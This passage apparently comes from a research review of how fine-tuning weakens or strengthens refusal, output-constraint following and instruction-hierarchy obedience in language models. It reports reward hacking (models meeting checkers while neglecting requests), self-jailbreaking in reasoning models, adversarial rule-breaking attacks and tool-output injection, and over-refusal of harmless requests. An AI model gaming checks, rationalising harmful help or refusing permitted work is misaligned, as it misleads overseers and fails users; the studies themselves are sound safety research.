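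The contrast was also smaller on XSTest, which pairs safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording. Runs that weakened refusal kept a median of 80% of the distance just before the answer, compared with 96% in the other runs. In Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, the runs that weakened refusal kept slightly more than the other runs. The signal at this position may therefore track refusal less closely when requests are harder to tell apart.

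Cao and colleagues don't claim that the change in this signal causes the loss of refusal, although the signal did change first. After 25 of the 200 training steps, in the runs that ended with weakened refusal, the signal had fallen to half its original strength, while harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. This lag could occur if the weaker signal causes the loss but models keep refusing until it falls below some threshold. It could also occur if some other change causes both.

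### Conflicting gradients and general drift

Training adjusts a model's weights along a *gradient*, the direction of change that improves its answers to some set of examples. Two gradients conflict when a step that improves one set of answers makes the other worse. If fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusal through such conflicts, fine-tuning on examples whose gradients don't conflict with the gradient for refusal should leave refusal intact.

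Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. They updated all its weights on 100 Alpaca examples, chosen either at random or because one of two published methods ranked them low in conflict with safety. They also tested two versions of the model with extra refusal training. Before the Alpaca training, the official model gave unsafe answers to 6% of harmful requests, and the other two gave none. The table shows the percentages after that training.

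| Version of the model | Random examples | Low conflict, first method | Low conflict, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Low-conflict examples weakened refusal less in five of the six comparisons and more in the sixth. At best, they prevented about a third of the rise in unsafe answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how much refusal weakens, but that the general drift of the weights during training is enough on its own to weaken it.

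But examples that conflict only slightly with refusal at the start of training can still weaken it, and they might conflict with it more later. A-GEM, which Alssum and colleagues tested, deals with both problems by comparing every training step with a set of stored refusals. For example, if a step on a mathematics problem would change two weights by (2, −1) and a step on the refusals would change them by (0, 1), part of the mathematics step would undo the refusal step. A-GEM removes that part and changes the weights by (2, 0).

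After ordinary training on mathematics, sentiment and code, Llama 2 7B gave unsafe answers to 66%, 6% and 46% of harmful requests, respectively. With A-GEM, the rate was at most 1.6% for all three. Conflict may therefore matter more than Guo and colleagues' selection experiment suggests. But the two experiments aren't directly comparable, because they used different models and data, and Alssum and colleagues trained with LoRA.

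Some evidence suggests that general drift matters too. Alssum and colleagues also tried a method that uses no safety examples and only keeps the network's final activations on the new training data close to their original values. The model then gave unsafe answers to 2% to 4% of harmful requests, but it solved fewer mathematics problems than after ordinary training (20% against 25%). In Guo and colleagues' experiments with LoRA, the official Llama model's rate of unsafe answers was 2% after training on 100 examples and 45% after 5,000.

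The direction of drift must matter as well as the amount, because networks can change a lot without losing refusal. In Cao and colleagues' runs that preserved refusal, activations just before the answer still moved by a median of 0.84 times the original distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts.

Guo and colleagues propose that refusal depends on a fragile pathway near the network's output. They measured how sensitive the probability of a refusal was to small changes in the weights. In part of the last layer, this sensitivity increased 11-fold after training, compared with 1.2-fold for correct answers to science questions. However, they calculated sensitivity from gradients, which are small when a model is almost certain to refuse and usually grow as refusal becomes less likely. The increase could therefore be partly a result of weaker refusal rather than its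 cause.

They also copied the last layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 97% of its preference for refusal words over compliance words. But those activations almost directly determine the next word, so copying them would have a large effect wherever in the network the change began. Cao and colleagues' probes suggest that the change began earlier, since the difference was visible by the middle layers in five of their eight models.

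### Displaced refusal signals and forgetting

Drift and conflict concern the weights. Another explanation is that fine-tuning moves the activations away from the directions that produce refusal. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, examined this in Llama 3.1 8B using cones of refusal directions like those that Wollschläger and colleagues found. During training, harmful requests activated the original cone less and less, and the cone itself rotated. However, their main demonstration used harmful training data, so it doesn't show that harmless data have the same effect.

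Cao and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusal without weakening its ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. After harmless training that weakened refusal, the two kinds of request kept only 43% of their original separation along the usual refusal direction, compared with 88% in the other runs. Their separation along the harmfulness direction didn't shrink.

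Asif and Amiri also fine-tuned models with a penalty for changing activations within the refusal cone. The rate of unsafe answers stayed close to the original, and the models still performed competitively on the new tasks. This is evidence that these changes contribute to the loss of refusal. But the penalty also limits how much the activations can change overall, so a useful control would penalise changes along the same number of random directions.

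Alssum and colleagues attribute the loss to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. In support, they found that mixing stored refusals into the new training kept unsafe answers below 1%. This doesn't establish the cause, because training on refusals could restore them whatever had weakened them. The method also worked much less well for Qi and colleagues, who added safety examples to GPT-3.5 Turbo's Alpaca training. The rate of the most harmful answers fell from 32% to between 20% and 22%, and 1,000 examples worked no better than 250.

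Cao and colleagues' results are evidence against forgetting if forgetting means losing the ability to recognise harm. A model could still forget to connect recognition with refusal, and displacement could be the form this takes inside the network. Guo and colleagues brought unsafe answers back to zero with only 10 safety examples after training a model on 100 Alpaca examples, and with 50 after training on 5,000. Such fast recovery suggests that much of what refusal depends on was still there.

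Starting the fine-tuned model's answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" also reduced unsafe answers, from 86% to 35% in one version of Llama. Guo and colleagues treat this as further evidence that the model kept its knowledge of harm, but it is weaker evidence, because a refusal naturally follows an apology, even in a model with no knowledge of harm.

Preserving or restoring refusal can also bring back mistaken refusals. Alssum and colleagues tested this with training data that included some harmful examples. After mathematics training with stored refusals, the model declined 14% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 1% after ordinary training. Limiting changes to the final activations kept unsafe answers almost as rare and reduced mistaken refusals to 3%, so most of the extra caution was avoidable.

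### How public fine-tunes differ

These experiments used a few standard datasets. To see what happens in practice, Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that people had published online, comparing eight variants of Llama 3.2 1B and four of Qwen3 1.7B with the official chat version of each. The table gives the average number of points lost on each of four measures, so a negative number means an improvement.

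| Measure | Llama variants | Qwen variants |
|---|---|---|
| Not assisting with harmful requests | 4.9 | −0.7 |
| Not assisting with cyberattacks | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| Avoiding over-refusal | −2.6 | 20.1 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 9.5 | 9.2 |

The Llama variants became less safe on average but refused slightly fewer harmless requests. The Qwen variants refused many more harmless requests without becoming much safer. In both groups, knowledge and reasoning fell more than safety did, so the losses were not limited to refusal.

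The averages hide large differences between models. Two models account for about four-fifths of the Llama group's net loss on harmful requests, and one of them is the untuned base model. The collection also includes models whose developers deliberately removed refusal or trained on harmful data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of harmless training. Developers also trained the Llama and Qwen variants for different purposes, so the contrast between families may come from that training rather than from the original models.

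One Qwen variant, tuned to call software functions, scored 18 points higher on refusing harmful requests but 30 points lower on avoiding over-refusal. Its knowledge and reasoning score hardly changed. The model seems to have become more likely to decline requests of all kinds, rather than better at recognising harm.

### Whether format compliance and system rules survive

Guo and colleagues' LoRA training on 5,000 Alpaca examples is the clearest case of a model losing refusal while keeping knowledge. The official Llama model's share of unsafe answers rose from 6% to 45%, while its MMLU score fell only from 68.6 to 65.3. When they updated all the weights, MMLU fell to 55.0 after 100 examples and to 28.0 after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Whether fine-tuning spares knowledge therefore depends on how the model is trained.

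A stable MMLU score doesn't show that a model still follows instructions. *InstructReplay* (2026) reports that training three models on factual questions lowered their scores by an average of 35 points on tests that require written answers, while their MMLU scores stayed within three points of where they started. One model, asked for a letter entirely in lowercase, wrote a single sentence that wasn't all lowercase. *RAFT* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also reports that training for specialist subjects lowered IFEval scores.

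*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) measured refusal and format compliance (using IFEval) after training Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B on Python problems. Refusal barely changed (Llama declined 98.5% of harmful requests before ordinary fine-tuning and 98.8% afterwards), so the experiment can't show whether format compliance survives when refusal weakens.

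| Study | Main measures besides answers to harmful requests | Output constraints tested |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Ordinary tasks | No |
| Cao and colleagues | Internal signals of harmfulness | No |
| Guo and colleagues | Knowledge, reading and science questions | No |
| Alssum and colleagues | The newly trained task, over-refusal | No |
| Han and Takahashi | Over-refusal, knowledge and reasoning | No |
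| *Low-Perplexity Token Learning* | IFEval, after code training | Yes |

These studies provide good evidence that refusal can weaken while a model still recognises harm, and some evidence that it can weaken without much loss of knowledge. They don't show that refusal can weaken without affecting the other kinds of compliance. For example, none of them reports whether the fine-tuned models still obeyed a system rule when a user challenged it.

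Cao and colleagues' models would be good ones to test, because some lost refusal and others kept it after the same amount of training. Researchers could test all of them on IFEval, on conflicts between system and user instructions, and on harmless requests that look harmful. If the Alpaca models had lost refusal but kept format compliance, and the GSM8K models had done the reverse, that would be a double dissociation between refusal and format compliance.

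## Training one kind of compliance and measuring the others

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model stop refusing harmful requests, but few studies of this effect checked format compliance. A double dissociation would also require training that changes how well a model meets output constraints without changing refusal. Training experiments can also reveal transfer, where practice on one kind of compliance improves another.

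### Rewarding what a program can check

Reinforcement learning for output constraints uses checkers like IFEval's. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a program scores each one by the share of constraints it meets. Suppose a customer asks why a router keeps restarting and wants an answer of under 50 words that includes the word "cable". Four answers meet two, one, one and none of these constraints, so they score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each score with the group's average, here 0.5, then makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely. The reward doesn't depend on whether an answer explains the restarts.

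If all four answers failed, they would score the same and the model would learn nothing from them. The method therefore depends on successes the model already produces occasionally. *VerIF* (2025) reports that two models were over 20% more likely to pass an IFEval prompt at least once in 64 attempts than in a single attempt. That leaves room for training to make existing successes more frequent. However, passing once in 64 attempts is a low bar, since a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would clear it 96% of the time.

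*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* used this method to test transfer from one constraint to another. The training prompts used IFEval's constraint types and 29 new ones, but none of IFBench's. Tülu 3 8B, an open model, improved from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. Within IFBench, its score rose from 7% to 48% on word-level constraints, but only from 45% to 53% on counting constraints.

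The unseen constraints were partly familiar, because the researchers wrote the 29 training types to teach building blocks such as copying and counting, which IFBench also requires. Transfer was incomplete even within a single type. When training and test used different ranges, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test, scores were consistently lower than when the ranges matched.

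The researchers also left out one category of constraint at a time from training. Omitting length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most, while omitting letter case or formatting hardly changed it. Before this training, the model already scored 94% on formatting and 83% on case, compared with 69% on length, so it had less to gain from practising those two. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the other categories teach a model to handle case and formatting.

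Leading models have improved greatly on IFBench since 2025. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* now puts Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9%.

### The cost to the answer itself

Higher constraint scores can come with worse answers. After constraint training, one model was asked to solve a problem about a flower shop's profits and include certain keywords, but it repeated the keywords in bold and never solved the problem. Tülu's score on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to judge general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3, while its scores for mathematics, knowledge and hard reasoning puzzles changed by at most 2.3 points. Adding a reward for answers that people would prefer kept the AlpacaEval score at 31.6, but the IFBench score then reached only 30%.

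Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found this trade-off in all five configurations they trained, using Qwen3 and Tülu 3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Average IFBench scores rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while a judge's rating of how well the answers addressed the request fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. Difficult constraints can get in the way of a good answer, so some loss may be unavoidable, but ratings also fell by 1.3 points on prompts where the model had already met the constraints before training.

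The same problem affects how we should interpret the strongest models' scores. Yoon and colleagues found that, among these models, those with higher IFBench scores tended to give worse answers to the underlying requests, although all of them answered well when the constraints were removed. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rating on one request fell from 9.3 to 2.0 when the reply also had to include exactly five numbers. The model passed the check with a reply that was little more than the digits 0 to 4.

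Constraint training also transferred poorly to broader tests, in which judges check each answer against a list of requirements. The trained models beat their originals in only 14 of 45 comparisons. Those 14 included four of the five comparisons on format, the measure closest to the training. The models improved in none of the 15 comparisons on the same benchmark's measures of wording, meaning and usefulness.

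This looks like evidence that following format instructions and following other instructions are separate abilities, but changing the reward produced a very different result. Before training, Yoon and colleagues had the original model answer each request once with the constraints and once without. They then calculated each answer's average probability per token, given the request alone. During training, an answer that met at least one constraint earned a small bonus if its probability lay between those two values. If its probability was lower, the answer kept only its score for constraints, and if it was higher, the answer earned nothing.

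The upper limit was necessary because repetitive text is highly predictable. When the researchers rewarded probability without a limit, Qwen3 1.7B's answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and filled with repeated phrases. With both limits, the average IFBench score rose to 34.6%, the ratings stayed at 4.6, and the models improved in 40 of the 45 broader comparisons.

Training on checkable constraints can therefore improve other kinds of instruction-following, if the reward also discourages neglecting the request. The poor transfer under the simpler reward seems to come largely from a change in the model's priorities. The request and the constraint are both instructions, but the simpler reward depended only on whether the model obeyed the constraint.

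### Mathematics training

Training a model to reason about mathematics often makes it worse at following constraints. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems with one to three constraints each, such as answering in Chinese or without commas. They trained four Qwen2.5 models on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter general model's average mathematics score from 13.6% to 28.4%, but the share of problems on which it met every constraint fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. Training the model to imitate worked solutions before reinforcement learning raised the mathematics score further, to 32.8%, and lowered compliance to 7.6%.

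The other three models provide weaker evidence. Before training, they met every constraint on at most 10% of the 420 problems, and no training method lowered that number by more than nine problems.

The loss also depends on the length of reasoning the model learns to produce. Fu and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek-R1 model further on mathematics, with different limits on response length.

| Longest response allowed in training | Mathematics | All constraints met |
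|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 36.1% | 17.1% |
| 1,000 tokens | 28.7% | 19.1% |
| 4,000 tokens | 40.0% | 16.9% |
| 8,000 tokens | 39.8% | 14.3% |

With the 4,000-token limit, the mathematics score rose by about four points and the model failed on just one more problem. A model can therefore improve at mathematics without losing much compliance, and part of the usual loss may come from the effect of long reasoning on the final answer.

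The training method can matter more than the subject. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on mathematics. Supervised training on worked solutions lowered Qwen's IFEval score from 66.2 to 22.0 and Gemma's from 69.3 to 23.9, while reinforcement learning lowered them to 59.6 and 68.1. The supervised training also used a learning rate 50 times as high, so larger changes to the weights may explain some of the difference.

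Cheng and colleagues also tested refusal in the same models. After the supervised training, Gemma did worse on everything tested outside mathematics. This looks like general damage, so the result can't be used to distinguish one kind of compliance from another.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that training models on harmless math or coding reasoning also makes them more willing to help with harmful requests. The effect appeared in s1 and in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, two families that Fu and colleagues tested on constraints. In their written reasoning, the models invented innocent motives for harmful requests. Reasoning training can weaken both constraint-following and refusal, but assuming good intentions wouldn't make a model use commas when told not to, so the two losses may have different causes even though the same training produces them.

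### Training on conflicts between system and user

Training on the instruction hierarchy is a better test of transfer, because some studies of it measured three kinds of compliance in the same models. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) made 7,192 training examples, each with a checkable constraint in the system prompt. In half of them, Claude Sonnet 4 had rewritten the user's message to conflict with the constraint, so that, for example, the system prompt required at least eight highlighted sections and the user asked for no special formatting. Training rewarded the models for meeting the system prompt's constraint, and they learned to reason about how the two messages related before answering. None of the examples concerned safety.

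In Qwen3-8B, the share of conflicts resolved correctly on IHEval rose from 46.5% to 63.5%. The model's score on IFBench, which has no such conflicts, rose from 31.0% to 38.2%, while its IFEval score fell from 88.1% to 87.4%. Although every training example had only one turn, success in multi-turn conflicts rose from 40.6% to 84.5%. Success in conflicts involving tool output rose much less, from 33.3% to 38.7%.

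A control with random rewards produced no gain on IHEval conflicts, so seeing the examples wasn't enough. Training on the same number of examples without any conflicts still raised Qwen3-8B's score on conflicts to 54.0%, perhaps because a model that is better at meeting a constraint is also more likely to meet it when a user objects.

The rewards in this experiment taught models both how to meet constraints and whose constraints to follow. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) separates the two more cleanly. It takes two text-processing instructions, runs both as Python programs, and trains the model to prefer one output over the other. Since each output carries out its instruction correctly, the comparison can teach only which instruction should take priority.

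### OpenAI's hierarchy training

In *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI team trained GPT-5-Mini on deliberately easy rules, such as including the word "kiwi" or keeping a PIN secret. During training, a second model repeatedly wrote messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini break the rules, revising those that failed. The rules were easy to follow, so when GPT-5-Mini broke one, it was usually because it had obeyed the wrong instruction.

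Across 16 tests, the trained model followed the higher-ranking instruction 94.1% of the time, up from 84.1% before training. In one set of conflicts between system and user instructions, it followed the system instruction 95% of the time, up from 84%, but its rate in conflicts between system and developer instructions stayed at 86%. Its scores on graduate-level science and competition mathematics hardly changed. In ordinary conversations, judges preferred its answers to those of an older model, o1, 66% of the time, down from 71%.

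With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Resistance to malicious instructions in tool output also improved, even without any added system text, from 44% to 100% on an internal test and from 88% to 91% on a public one. Both gains came on tasks close to what the model practised, upholding one instruction when a lower-ranking message contradicted it.

The training data also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and refusing one counted as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left these requests out, the safety score rose from 95.7% to 97.4%, but helpfulness on the same safety-sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3% because the model refused more often.

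### What was trained and what changed

The table shows percentages before and after training. A blank means the study reported no comparable result. Scores for output constraints come from IFBench, except in the last row, which uses MathIF. In the rows for Zheng and colleagues, the results on harmful and harmless requests come from WildJailbreak, a set of requests disguised to get past refusal, and the models had safety rules in the system prompt.

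| Training and model | Output constraints | System over user | Harmful requests resisted | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints, Tülu 3 8B (*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*) | 25.5 → 44.6 | | | |
| Constraints, average of five configurations (Yoon and colleagues) | 27.0 → 44.9 | | | |
| Constraints without conflicts, Qwen3-8B (Zheng and colleagues) | 31.0 → 35.2 | 46.5 → 54.0 | 36.0 → 42.1 | 99.2 → 99.6 |
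| Constraints without conflicts, Phi-4-mini-reasoning (Zheng and colleagues) | 19.1 → 29.9 | 20.0 → 22.1 | 12.0 → 5.5 | 98.4 → 99.6 |
| Constraints, half with conflicts, Qwen3-8B (Zheng and colleagues) | 31.0 → 38.2 | 46.5 → 63.5 | 36.0 → 58.8 | 99.2 → 97.6 |
| Constraints, half with conflicts, Phi-4-mini-reasoning (Zheng and colleagues) | 19.1 → 33.1 | 20.0 → 38.3 | 12.0 → 28.9 | 98.4 → 96.0 |
| Easy rules under attack, GPT-5-Mini (Guo and colleagues) | | 84 → 95 | 93.4 → 99.3 | 91 → 90 |
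| Mathematics by reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5 7B (Fu and colleagues) | 16.0 → 10.5 | | | |

Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small Microsoft model, comes closest to a double dissociation between format compliance and refusal. After constraint training without conflicts, its score on output constraints rose from 19.1% to 29.9%, while its score on resisting harmful requests fell from 12.0% to 5.5%. The trained and original versions each did better than the other on one measure, as Shallice's test requires.

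But the trained copy also declined fewer harmless requests. If every failed attack counts as a refusal, d′, which measures how well refusals track harm, was about 1.0 before training and 1.1 after. The model seems to have become more compliant with requests of all kinds without getting worse at telling harmful ones from harmless ones. The crossover disappears once the refusal score accounts for over-refusal.

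The gains in Qwen3-8B need the same check. Training with conflicts raised its resistance to harmful requests by almost 23 points, but d′ rose only from about 2.05 to 2.20, so most of the gain came from the model declining requests more readily. The d′ estimates are rough because the models declined so few harmless requests. Qwen3-14B trained on conflicts without written reasoning is a more extreme case. Only 0.15% of harmful requests succeeded, but the model answered just 12.8% of harmless ones.

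Another study suggests that constraint training can leave refusal largely intact, but it reports only an average across tasks. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on IFEval-style constraints and tested them on five other tasks, two of them about safety. Reinforcement learning did not noticeably lower the average score on those five tasks, while supervised training lowered it more. If a model lost 10 points on each safety test and stayed the same on the other three tasks, the average would fall by only four points, and gains on those tasks could offset even that.

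### Whether the safety gains are a transfer to refusal

Zheng and colleagues described safety as a special case of instruction conflict and tested it as one. They used a system prompt to instruct the models not to answer questions about dangerous subjects, such as bomb-making. A model that refused could have been following this instruction rather than its developer's refusal training.

Harmful requests to Qwen3-8B succeeded 86.7% of the time without the written rules and 70.5% with them. Adding an instruction to think about the hierarchy lowered this to 64.1%, and training then lowered it to 41.3%. The rules and the instruction together account for about half of the total reduction, and training accounts for the other half. The untrained model had the same rules, so they alone can't explain the reduction from training, but training may have helped only by making the model obey them more reliably.

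Testing whether ordinary refusal also improved requires giving the trained model harmful requests with no safety rules in its system prompt. Neither study reports this test. Guo and colleagues tested the original model with and without the rules, but the trained model only with them. If the trained model were safer than the original when neither had the rules, that would be better evidence that training on the hierarchy changes something refusal depends on. If it weren't, obeying a written safety rule and refusing without one would look more like separate capabilities.

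The results do support a link between obeying different kinds of system rules. After training on simple constraints that a program could check, the models got better at obeying broadly worded rules about harm. The simplest explanation is that both draw on a common tendency to put the system's instruction first. That tendency doesn't extend equally to every source of instructions. Qwen3-8B improved only slightly on tool conflicts, and GPT-5-Mini's result on conflicts between system and developer instructions didn't change.

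All this evidence comes from training models on constraints and the instruction hierarchy, then measuring safety. None of the experiments in the table trained a model only to refuse and then measured how well it followed word limits, JSON formats or an operator's rule.
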